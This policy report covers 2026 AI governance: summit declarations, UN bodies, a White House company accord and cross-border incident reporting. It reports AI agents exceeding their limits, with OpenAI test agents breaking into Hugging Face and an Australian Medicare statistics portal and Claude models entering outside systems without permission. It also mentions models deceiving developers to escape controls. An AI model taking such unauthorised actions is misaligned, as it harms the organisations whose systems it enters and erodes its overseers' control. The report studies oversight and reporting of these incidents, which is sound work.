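India wanted to spread the benefits of AI to more countries and to present itself as a counterweight to the United States and China. Its declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, including access to AI resources, science, economic growth, training and trusted systems. The text was due on a Friday but came out late on Saturday, 21 February, according to Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026).

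Eighty-six countries and two organisations, the EU and a UN agricultural fund, were the first to sign the New Delhi Declaration (combining Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges 'secure, trustworthy' AI but offers no binding steps*, 2026, and ThePrint, 2026). The total later reached 91, more supporters than any earlier summit text had (Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact*).

The New Delhi declaration was easy to support because it contained only voluntary initiatives. Its signatories also emphasised respect for national sovereignty, which probably made it easier for Washington to accept. They described secure and robust AI as "foundational to building trust and maximizing societal and economic benefits". Governments treated safety mainly as a condition for getting people to use AI, whereas at Bletchley they had treated it as protection against catastrophe.

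### Did the series lose its purpose?

The change shows in the summits' names, which went from "Safety" in Britain to "Action" in France and "Impact" in India. Before Paris, Velasco and colleagues had warned that a wide agenda could draw in many more technology companies and mix discussion of the most dangerous systems with older arguments, such as those about social media. They thought no other forum was devoted to the most capable AI. If they were right, governments lost a forum in Paris that they could not easily replace, and the missing risk thresholds are the best evidence of that loss.

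*Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) praised the move from "theoretical hazards" to spreading AI's benefits around the world. Five months later, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the hazards no longer look theoretical. The case for including more countries is stronger. Britain invited only three African countries to Bletchley (Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda) and two from Latin America (Brazil and Chile), but a cyber attack or an engineered disease could also harm the countries it left out. Governments without advanced AI also have good reason to ask for computing power and training before they discuss the dangers of systems they cannot afford.

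A summit can include these countries and still discuss catastrophic risk. Velasco and colleagues propose two parallel sets of talks. A core group would negotiate on advanced AI, possibly with the leading companies as observers, and a wider group would discuss how to use AI in the public interest. The core group would meet between summits, and three successive hosts would plan the agenda together so that a new host could not simply drop unfinished work.

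The proposal would bring back some of the exclusion it is meant to fix, because none of the 16 members suggested for the core group is from Africa or Latin America. The group would also need the United States and China to agree on a safety text, which they have not done at a summit since Bletchley. Still, a core group that meets regularly could at least finish setting the thresholds.

### Geneva in 2027

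Switzerland will host the next summit, on 21 and 22 June 2027, at the Palexpo exhibition centre in Geneva. President Guy Parmelin announced the handover in New Delhi, and the United Arab Emirates will host in 2028, according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The Swiss government set out its plans for the June 2027 Geneva AI summit on 12 August 2026. Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the particle physics laboratory CERN, will run the preparations with a budget of nearly 6 million francs (ICTjournal's *Le Conseil fédéral fixe le cap du Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026)). The summit will take place back to back with AI for Good, an annual UN technology conference. It has two priorities, prosperity for all and the "trustworthy, responsible and safe use" of AI, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils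 Agenda* (2026).

The word "use" could hinder anyone who wants the Geneva summit to return to frontier risks, because a developer can lose control of a system before anyone outside the company uses it. A government that wants to discuss this risk should raise it with Gianotti's team well before the sherpas have a draft, since adding a subject to a finished agenda is much harder. The Swiss also want to connect science more closely with rule-making, which gives them a reason to revive the thresholds.

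### The United Nations route

The UN can give every country a seat in its talks, which the summits cannot. In 2025, the General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and limited both to non-military AI.

The panel can assess evidence but cannot set rules. It avoided policy advice in its first report but has since called for stronger protections after the Hugging Face attack, according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026). That call comes close to a recommendation. The panel will need to keep its assessments separate from policy advice if governments that dislike regulation are to keep trusting its evidence.

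The Dialogue lets governments compare their views in public, but it cannot pass binding rules. Its first session, in July 2026, brought several thousand people from more than 170 countries to Geneva, according to La Télé's *Sommet mondial de l'IA à Genève* (2026). The Swiss minister Albert Rösti, speaking for some 40 countries, asked for processes in which companies and civil society genuinely take part. A small country can use the Dialogue to put on record a problem that the summit hosts have ignored, but it would still have to persuade the governments of countries with AI companies to act.

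The Security Council is the only one of the three bodies that can impose obligations on every UN member. A binding resolution needs nine of its 15 votes and no veto from Britain, China, France, Russia or the United States. The Council first met to discuss AI risks in 2023, and the US secretary of state chaired another meeting in 2024. At a meeting chaired by France on 23 September 2026, it heard from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Clément Delangue of Hugging Face and Bengio (Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*), none of whom had a vote.

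The executives disagreed about the main danger. Amodei told the Council that AI could be "a risk to humanity as a whole" if people managed it poorly. Delangue, whose company had been attacked by OpenAI's agents, thought the biggest risk was that only a few companies and countries would have powerful AI. He also warned against "fear-based narratives", according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). Altman argued that labs in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone, and that preventing this would require international cooperation.

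The governments disagreed more. The day before, President Trump had told the General Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. His science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council that the United States opposed a global regulator and wanted cooperation to focus on sharing good practice. China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for stronger regulation and emergency response mechanisms, while Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said public safety could not be left to technology companies (Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026)). The United States holds a veto, so the Council will not create a global regulator while Trump's policy stands.

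Amodei's most practical suggestion was for the Council to seek narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. A 1972 treaty already bans biological weapons, and a 2004 Security Council resolution requires states to keep them from terrorists, so a new resolution that only repeated the ban would add little. A more useful resolution would require each country with frontier labs to make them test their models for this danger before release and report the results to its government. The United States currently asks its companies to give such access voluntarily, so it would have to change its policy before it could vote for the resolution.

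## Agreeing commitments with the heads of AI companies

A UN resolution or a summit text can oblige only governments. A government that wants a lab to admit an auditor must therefore pass a law or persuade the chief executive to promise it. A promise is much quicker to get. For example, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, about a week after two dinner guests, one of whom ran a company the accord was meant to restrain, reportedly first discussed it.

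### What a government can offer or threaten

A chief executive is most likely to make a promise if the company gives up little by doing so, if rivals make it too, or if refusing would lead to something worse. Governments can offer contracts, help with permits for data centres, and a say in future rules. They can also threaten a law, an investigation, the loss of contracts or limits on exports. After the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June 2026, no lab could assume that a government would not carry out a threat to limit exports.

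The Trump administration could also threaten the companies with a stricter plan. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan relayed a Politico report on the plan, which cited a senior White House official and other unnamed sources. Senior officials wanted an industry body modelled on FINRA, the private regulator that American stockbrokers must join and that can fine or expel them. The body would have tested advanced models for security risks before release. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the idea, but Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told Trump in a call in mid-August that he opposed it. David Sacks instead proposed a voluntary association like the one that represents Hollywood studios, which Elon Musk favoured.

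The accord is much closer to what Sacks wanted. AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* reports that on the morning of the signing, Trump promised that the government would not limit AI development or support "guardrails". This also weakened his own position, because the executives who came to lunch a few hours later knew that refusing to sign would probably have few consequences for them.

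An official who wants a stronger promise should keep the harsher option open until the companies have signed. In this case, the official could have told them that the FINRA-style plan would go ahead unless they agreed to publish their audits. She would have needed the president's support first, because executives who can call him would soon have found out whether she had it.

### From a state dinner to a signed page

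*How Zuckerberg shaped Trump's AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) traced the accord to a conversation between Zuckerberg and the House speaker, Mike Johnson. They sat next to each other at the state dinner for Xi Jinping and discussed concerns about AI regulation, according to NDTV's *How State Dinner Chat Led To Big Tech's New AI Pact* (2026). Zuckerberg then talked to Jensen Huang of Nvidia about principles that the main AI companies could agree on before their next meeting with Trump. He sent a draft to other executives, and Huang helped bring in their companies.

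*‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026) reports that Gold's account came from one unnamed source and that two more confirmed it. Politico separately confirmed the account, citing five people familiar with the meeting. The sources could work for Meta, a rival or the White House, and each might have a reason to exaggerate Zuckerberg's part. The final text, the signatures and the executives' remarks to reporters are public, but the dinner conversation, the circulation of the draft and Huang's recruiting are known only through unnamed sources.

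If the account is right, an executive who had opposed having a regulator wrote the alternative to one. Governments often let companies write the first draft because companies know what they can deliver. This gives the drafter a large advantage, since everyone else argues about what the draft says and may not notice what is missing. A government with no time to write the first draft should at least bring a short list of points the text must cover, such as who sees the auditor's report.

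Trump signed the accord with Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, Huang, Musk for xAI, and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Several others attended the meeting but did not sign. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Jeff Bezos of Amazon, Satya Nadella of Microsoft, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, and Alex Karp and Shyam Sankar of the software company Palantir. Eastern Eye's *Why were Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang, Greg Brockman and Satya Nadella* adds Nikesh Arora of the security company Palo Alto Networks and Hock Tan of the chip maker Broadcom.

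Most of these companies are not frontier labs, so their signatures would have added little. But Microsoft and Amazon develop their own models and supply computing power to other labs. Zuckerberg wrote afterwards that the leaders of "every major American lab" had committed themselves, which is true only if Microsoft and Amazon don't count as major labs.

### The four layers

The accord is one page long, plus a page for signatures. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reprints much of its text. The companies promised four layers of control for frontier models.

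| Layer | What each company promises | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | To monitor models' capabilities and alignment (whether they behave as intended) during training and use, in areas such as cyber, biological and chemical threats; to ensure that they do not hack "in unintended ways" | Which result would stop a release |
| Internal team | To empower staff to check that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems | Whether the team can overrule an executive |
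| External auditor or evaluator | To have an independent outsider assess whether the controls work | Who chooses the auditor, what the auditor may see, and who reads the findings |
| Board committee | To have independent directors oversee the controls, receive reports from all these teams and ensure that problems are fixed | How soon, and whether anybody outside the company finds out |

The promise about hacking responds to incidents that had already happened. According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. The phrase "in unintended ways" is reasonable because security teams deliberately use models to attack their own systems, but it also lets a company decide afterwards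 what it had intended.

The board committee may turn out to be the most useful layer. On the day of the signing, as Basu noted, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If the report is correct, staff saw the danger but executives did not act. The executives might also have ignored another internal team that reported to them, whereas a committee of independent directors could have asked why nobody had followed up the warnings.

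None of the four layers gives the government anything. The auditors report to the board, and the companies did not promise to publish the findings or send them to CAISI, the US testing body. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system for the government to examine models before release. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the September accord as an apparent shift away from that approach and towards self-policing.

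According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the companies did not agree on a common auditor or testing method, but they promised to meet regularly to develop standards. Until those standards exist, six auditors could each apply a different test and all report that the controls work.

Without Zuckerberg's original draft, it is hard to say how much the text changed in negotiation. The final version has one typical compromise, a sentence saying that over time "it may make sense" to turn the steps into law. Executives can sign that whether they want a law or hope there will never be one. The next sentence is firmer. It commits the companies to the controls whether or not a law requires them, so none can later drop its auditor on the grounds that it was waiting for Congress.

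### What the companies have done since

The accord set no deadlines or penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that about ten people might "watch over the whole enterprise". Five days later he announced the Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, and its members met the six companies on 3 December.

The White House then published the first dates, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story, and the Brazilian site TNOnline's *EUA*:

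- By 31 December 2026, each company will form its internal team and hire an external auditor. The companies will also announce a timetable for technical controls in critical areas, including cyber and biological security.
- By 31 January 2027, they will have minimum standards for their internal controls.
- Also by 31 January, each company "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

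The companies "agreed" to hire auditors and "committed" to minimum standards, but they will only "aim" to hold the board review. This is the weakest of the promises, although the review is the step most likely to bring bad news to people who can act on it.

Another problem is that the companies will hire their auditors up to a month before they have minimum standards for the auditors to check. Financial auditors compare a company's books with accounting rules that someone else wrote, but AI has no equivalent rules yet. The companies acknowledged at the meeting that they need standards for auditing. In their first reports, the auditors may therefore be able to describe what each company does but not judge whether it is enough.

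The signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that four AI companies founded in 2023. By 2025 its members were OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon. If the membership has not changed, Nvidia and xAI will be working through a group they do not belong to. Microsoft and Amazon will also be helping to shape standards they have not promised to meet, which could be useful if it leads them to join the accord.

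All of these dates come from the White House's statement, which was published before the earliest of them, so it is too soon to say whether any company has kept its promise. In January, a sceptic should look for the name of each auditor, a description of what the auditor may examine, and evidence that the company changed something. Evidence of change matters because, as AP pointed out, the companies were already taking some of the steps or had promised them before.

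### How earlier promises compare

Governments had obtained similar promises since 2023. The value of such promises depends largely on how specific they are, how anyone can check them, and whether they have a deadline.

| Promise | How specific | How anyone can check | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Eight commitments, many of them vague | No monitoring; outsiders rely on what companies publish | None; they last until laws cover the same issues |
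| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | A published safety framework with risk thresholds that each company sets itself | Easy to see whether a framework exists, hard to see whether the company follows it | The Paris summit, February 2025 |
| Access agreements with the UK and US institutes | Access to important new models; detailed terms mostly private | The institute knows whether it got access; the public depends on what it publishes | Before release, at least for some models |
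| Embedded evaluators, September 2026 | Outsiders work inside the company | The evaluators can check, if their contracts let them speak | Left to each company |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Four layers of control, without technical standards | An auditor and a board committee, with no duty to publish | None at first; dates added in December |

The 2023 commitments included testing by outsiders, information sharing, security, watermarks and research on social risks. The first seven companies applied them only to models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The commitments therefore covered no existing product, and a company that stayed slightly behind the leader might never have had to do anything. When eight more companies joined that September, the White House greatly improved the terms by changing the comparison to each company's own best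 model.

At Seoul, 16 companies promised to define the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. This was the strongest promise on paper because it could stop a profitable product, but each company chose its own threshold. The companies had until the Paris summit in February 2025 to publish their frameworks, and this deadline helped. By March, the testing organisation METR counted 12 companies with published frameworks, out of 20 that had signed by then. Readers could name the companies that had missed the deadline, which was not possible with the 2023 commitments.

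Access agreements began with a much looser promise of "early or priority access", which Rishi Sunak announced in June 2023. In February 2024, the Financial Times reported that companies were pressing Britain's AISI to explain its tests and how long they would take. In April 2024, Politico reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI and Meta had not given AISI access to their next models before release, and that Anthropic had launched its latest models without AISI testing them first. Google DeepMind had reportedly allowed some early testing.

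These reports do not prove bad faith. The public wording did not specify which models AISI would see, how early or in what form, so a company could believe it had kept its promise while AISI believed it had not. In August 2024, the American institute signed written agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI for access to major new models before and after release. Late that year, the two institutes published joint pre-release tests of one model from each company. The written terms probably helped, although the institutes had also had another year to hire testers. Even so, Britain lost access to some models in 2026.

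In his September essay, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding evaluators in the company, and Sam Altman said that OpenAI would do the same. Embedded evaluators could see things that a pre-release test would miss, because they can watch a model during training and internal testing, which is when agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems. But evaluators who rely on a company for access, and perhaps for pay, may hesitate to criticise it. The contract should therefore let evaluators warn a government without the company's permission and bar the company from dismissing them for doing so.

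### Did the companies keep the 2023 promises?

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the first comprehensive study of compliance with the 2023 commitments. The researchers used the original wording to split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats. They applied these questions to all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024. A company scored a point only if its own public documents, up to the end of 2024, showed that it had done what it promised.

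| Result | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| OpenAI, the highest | 83% |
| Apple, the lowest | 13% |
| Average for securing model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies scored zero for protecting their model weights, including Meta and Nvidia, which both signed the 2026 accord. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum had the six highest overall scores, all at least 60%. Companies that had signed early also tended to score higher.

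Wang and colleagues could count only what companies had disclosed, and apart from the commitment on public reporting, the companies had never promised to disclose their work. A score of 53% therefore does not mean that they broke almost half their promises. The problem is worst for security, because describing how a lab guards its model weights could help a thief. Some companies that signed also develop few models of their own, so they had little to protect. High scores can overstate the effect of the commitments, because a large lab publishes many documents, some of which would have earned points even if it had signed nothing.

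The study is much better evidence about whether the companies can be held to account than about how they behaved. More than a year after most companies had signed, a team that searched hundreds of documents often could not tell whether the companies had kept their promises. Wang and colleagues recommend more precise commitments, with different ones for different kinds of company. They also recommend a public report after six months on what each company did, which the accord's signatories did not promise.

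A later assessment points the same way, but it covered safety in general rather than the promises that Wang and colleagues studied. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute graded seven AI companies, some of which had never made those promises. Anthropic got the best overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of much more powerful systems. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, so a defender of the companies could question its choice of criteria.

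### What happens after a breach

Very little usually happens when a company is accused of breaking its commitments. Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 and took weeks to publish detailed safety information. That August, 60 British parliamentarians signed a letter accusing Google of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honouring them, and told *Time* magazine that AISI had received the model only after its release. The Seoul text set no deadline for publishing each model's test results, so there was no agreed way to settle the argument. Google received some bad publicity, but nobody could fine it.

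A government has indirect ways to punish a broken promise. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that deceives its customers, which might include publicly claiming to use an outside auditor when it has none. Officials can also copy a promise into a government contract and end the contract if the company breaks it. Both methods need a statement precise enough to be proven false, such as "We will hire an external auditor by 31 December". A promise to "have robust controls" is probably too vague.

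### The case for and against voluntary promises

The strongest practical argument for a voluntary promise is speed. Six companies agreed to outside audits in about a week, while Congress had spent three years discussing AI without passing a comprehensive law. A promise can also cover several countries at once, and it lets companies try different methods before a government requires one. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, told AP that the accord was meant to balance regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety.

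Promises can also make a later law easier to pass. In September 2025, California passed a law requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks, much as companies had promised to do in Seoul. The promise may not have caused the law, but a company that had already published a framework would have found it hard to argue that writing one was impossible.

The main argument against such commitments is that companies write the terms themselves and will leave out whatever would burden them most. Wang and colleagues warn that a public promise can make a company appear to have acted when it has changed nothing. This may reduce the pressure for a law. Sacks, for example, said after the signing that companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told AP that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between labs would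 reduce the danger. Robin Jia, another professor at the University of Southern California, doubted that the public should put "so much faith in self-policing" when the consequences of hacking incidents will grow as models improve.

The evidence supports using promises for steps that cost companies little, that outsiders can see, and that have a deadline. Most of the companies that signed in Seoul published a framework by about the date they had promised. The evidence is much weaker for steps that outsiders cannot see, such as securing model weights, and there is almost none for the most important promise, to hold back a profitable model that is too dangerous. That promise needs to be backed by law, because a company under pressure from investors and rivals has the strongest reason to break it when keeping it matters most.

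Clayton's task force could still improve the accord without waiting for Congress by asking each company to sign a text like this: "By 31 January we will name our auditor and publish what the auditor may examine. By 30 June the auditor will send its full findings to CAISI and publish a summary. If we miss either date, we will explain why within a week." Some companies might refuse, and Microsoft and Amazon have not signed even the current, weaker version. Even then, Clayton would learn which of these steps needs a law before his report to the president is due around the start of February.

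## Reporting an AI incident to a government

The White House accord commits six companies to ensure that their models do not hack "in unintended ways", but it does not require them to tell anyone if a model does. Several models hacked in unintended ways in 2026. The aftermath is best documented for an incident involving a health statistics portal in Australia, where the government has released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about it.

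### The Medicare breach

On 18 June 2026, OpenAI was testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked some of the usual safeguards. One task was to find how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model struggled to find the figure in published statistics, so it gained unauthorised access to the system behind the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the agency Services Australia runs the reporting service. The model opened non-public files, but OpenAI says it has found no evidence that they included anyone's medical records.

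OpenAI took 55 days to notice the Medicare breach and another 29 days to tell Australia. It began to review earlier tests after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, and its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the 29-day delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

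Sam Altman had an opportunity to raise the breach with the Australian government in person. On 1 September he met Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister and defence minister, but the breach did not come up, according to a Guardian Australia report relayed by Antena 3's *Culmea ironiei*. Altman may not have known about it. If so, OpenAI's security team had gone three weeks without telling him by the time of the meeting.

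OpenAI reported the breach on 10 September, 84 days after it happened, in an email to an address for security tips from the public. The email described a "security vulnerability" and offered a briefing. Staff checked the inbox once a day, and it attracted hoaxes, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. The news then moved slowly up through the government.

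| Date in 2026 | Who learned of the breach |
|---|---|
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team |
| 11 September | Services Australia's cyber security staff, about 36 hours after the email arrived |
| 14 September | The agency's technology executives, who heard only of a "potential vulnerability" |
| 15 September | The Australian Signals Directorate |
| By 19 September | The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and Australia's AI Safety Institute |
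| 24 September | The public |

The date for the Signals Directorate comes from TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, and most of the other dates come from the released documents, which show that Australia lost time too. Services Australia has a security centre that works around the clock, but OpenAI's email went to an inbox outside it. Staff then spent several days checking that the weakness was real, and the prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email arrived. A phone call to the Signals Directorate would probably have saved most of a week.

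### What Australia did next

The government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI on 22 September, according to KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026). The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, then complained to Altman by phone and announced the breach from New York, where both men were attending the UN General Assembly. He said Altman had acknowledged that OpenAI's protocols "were not up to scratch", as quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says*.

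Services Australia closed the portal and moved its data to more secure systems. Albanese's department set up a taskforce to review how the government handles AI-related cyber incidents, while the Signals Directorate helped with a separate forensic investigation. The government also wanted to know why its own systems had missed the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The taskforce's findings will inform the AI safety law the government plans to introduce in 2027.

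OpenAI apologised on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, flew to Sydney and told a parliamentary committee on 6 October that the response "was not good enough". He said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information" (Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*). He promised that OpenAI would in future notify affected parties immediately and update them regularly, and said it would support mandatory reporting (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

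Kwon also agreed that Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email, which makes it difficult to decide on punishment. Australia is considering whether anyone broke its computer crime laws and whether to involve the police. If a company expects its own report to start a prosecution, its lawyers have a reason to delay the report or make it vague. But a company that could escape all consequences by reporting a breach would have less reason to control its agents. A sensible law would punish late reporting separately and let courts be more lenient about the breach when the company reported it promptly and completely.

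### How the Hugging Face breach differed

| | Medicare portal | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|
| Breach | 18 June | 11–13 July |
| Victim discovers it | After OpenAI's email | By 16 July |
| OpenAI links it to its own agents | By 12 August | 20 July |
| Notification | 10 September, by email | Hugging Face already knew of the attack |
| First public account | 24 September, by Albanese | 16 July, by Hugging Face |
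| Detailed account from OpenAI | 28 September | 26 August |

The public learned of the Hugging Face attack three days after it ended, compared with 98 days for the Medicare breach. The Hugging Face dates come mainly from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (August 2026).

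Most of the difference comes from whether the victims noticed the breach. Hugging Face noticed the attack and published what it knew before OpenAI knew its own agents were responsible. OpenAI could hardly have kept quiet after that, and it admitted its agents' part before the end of July. In Australia nobody had noticed the breach, so OpenAI controlled when the news came out. A reporting rule therefore matters most for breaches that victims miss.

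### What to settle beforehand

A company should first decide whether an incident is serious, mainly by considering whose system its model entered. Marles called the Medicare information "not particularly sensitive", yet the prime minister was dealing with the breach within hours of his staff understanding it. Any unauthorised entry into a government's system should count as serious, whatever the files contain.

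Some cases will be unclear. OpenAI's review also found activity on three other Australian government sites. At the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, its agents appear to have downloaded only public material, though they also tried and failed to get past access controls. At Victoria's health department, they used an exposed access key to retrieve settings and survey statistics. OpenAI could not tell whether outsiders were supposed to see these, but the department knew. A company that waits to report until it finishes investigating may therefore be waiting for facts that only the victim has.

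A lab whose model has entered another organisation's system should call that organisation and the national cyber agency. A lab that operates worldwide needs a tested list of these contacts, with phone numbers that somebody answers at night. Governments can help by publishing one number for AI incidents and deciding in advance who must hear about a call within the hour. In Australia, the list of who to notify would include the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the prime minister's office.

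A 24-hour deadline for the first report seems reasonable, counted from when the company has good reason to think its model entered a government system. The company will get some details wrong at that stage, so it should separate what it has confirmed from what it is still checking. For the Medicare breach, the first message could have read: "On 18 June one of our models entered your statistics server without permission. We have seen no sign that it opened patient records, but we have not finished checking. Please treat any passwords on the server as compromised. We will call again tomorrow."

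OpenAI told Services Australia by email that the review had found no evidence of access to credentials, meaning passwords or keys. But according to IT-Online, the company's statement of 28 September listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. An agency that relied on the email could have left its credentials unchanged for more than two weeks.

A company that reports every suspicion will overwhelm a small agency with false alarms, and OpenAI's review covers billions of test runs. But by 12 August, OpenAI had more than a suspicion in the Medicare case, so the size of its review does not explain the 29-day delay that followed.

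The two sides also need to agree on who tells the public. The released messages show that government staff worried OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready. On 16 September, OpenAI had published a new framework for disclosing its models' misbehaviour, along with six cases that did not include the Australian one. Under the framework, cases that affect someone else go on a "Slow Track", though the company aims to publish a first notice as soon as possible. Letting the victim speak first is fair, because it may need time to fix the vulnerability. But the company should set a date after which it will publish anyway. Otherwise, a government could use the arrangement to hide its own poor security.

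Finally, each side should name one person who will still be responsible a month later. The company's person should check every public answer against the record. Kwon told the committee he did not think OpenAI had used AI to write its email to Services Australia. Days later, Guardian Australia reported that the company's legal and security teams had used AI for parts of the text, though people checked the final version. The error was small, but it gave Australians another reason to doubt the company's account.

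### Legal duties and their reach

Frontier developers have legal reporting duties in the EU and California, and New York's begin on 1 January 2027.

| Law | Who must report, and to whom | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55, and the code of practice for general-purpose AI | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models, to the Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, such as deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and, under the code, serious cyber security breaches | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for cyber breaches, 10 for deaths and 15 for other serious harm |
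| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Frontier developers, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Mainly incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and some cases where a model deceives its developer to escape controls | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, to the state | Critical safety incidents, in terms close to California's | 72 hours |

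The EU's exact deadlines for reporting incidents are in its voluntary code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta refused. A company that has not signed must still report without undue delay, and would have to justify its own interpretation of "undue delay".

None of these laws requires a developer to notify a foreign government harmed by its model. EU law comes closest, because a report to the AI Office may also go to a national authority in a member state. If OpenAI's agent had entered a French health agency's server, the code's five-day reporting limit would have expired around 17 August. But OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious enough to require a report, or that the Act did not cover an experimental model it never meant to sell.

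California's law would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach, because nobody died or was hurt. The law's threshold for catastrophe is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The state's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government, which could then warn an ally, but neither has to.

The 1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments agreed after the Chernobyl accident, is a better model. A country where an accident releases radiation across a border must promptly notify the countries it may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. An AI version would need two steps, since the company usually learns of an incident before its government does. The company would report to its own government within a day or so, and to the victim at the same time. Its government would then have to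 make sure the affected country's government knew.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The incident channel that Trump and Xi agreed to in September 2026 could do part of this for the United States and China. Stan reported that the Americans had earlier proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. When the two governments announced the channel, they also promised faster work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News. That appears to be a separate project, so an accident with a military AI system might be reported through either one.

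The two governments have not publicly defined "incident" or named the offices that will run the channel. The channel could be a telephone line, an exchange of written messages or a list of contacts. It is also unclear whether either side would have to use it, or whether a warning would have to come with evidence.

The choice of which incidents to report could matter most. If officials keep to the American proposal and report only threats to national security, they might leave out a case like the Medicare breach, in which an agent entered a government system but took nothing very sensitive. Such cases are likely to be the most common, and they could easily cause a misunderstanding. For example, if an American company's agent entered a Chinese hospital's network, Chinese investigators who traced it to American servers might well suspect a US intelligence agency. American officials could explain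 in a quick message that a company had lost control of a test and had stopped it.

Washington would first have to know about the incident. No federal law required OpenAI to tell the US government about the Medicare breach when the company found it in August. A fast line is of little use if Washington learns of an incident weeks late, so the United States also needs a domestic reporting duty. Beijing would need a reason to believe the message, too. As evidence, the company could supply records of what the agent did, after removing anything that would help an attacker.

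### Lessons from earlier hotlines

A hotline can also fail because nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, tried to reach his Chinese counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two countries had set up for crises. The Chinese military did not connect the call. China's defence ministry later said that the United States had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. Kimmel warns that the same could happen in a politically sensitive AI incident.

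The failure was political, since the equipment was available. A minister who takes a call during a dispute has to say something, and may seem to accept the caller's version of events. Chinese commanders may also have to wait for the party leadership to decide what they can say. A line that requires a senior person to talk immediately is therefore likely to fail when relations are worst.

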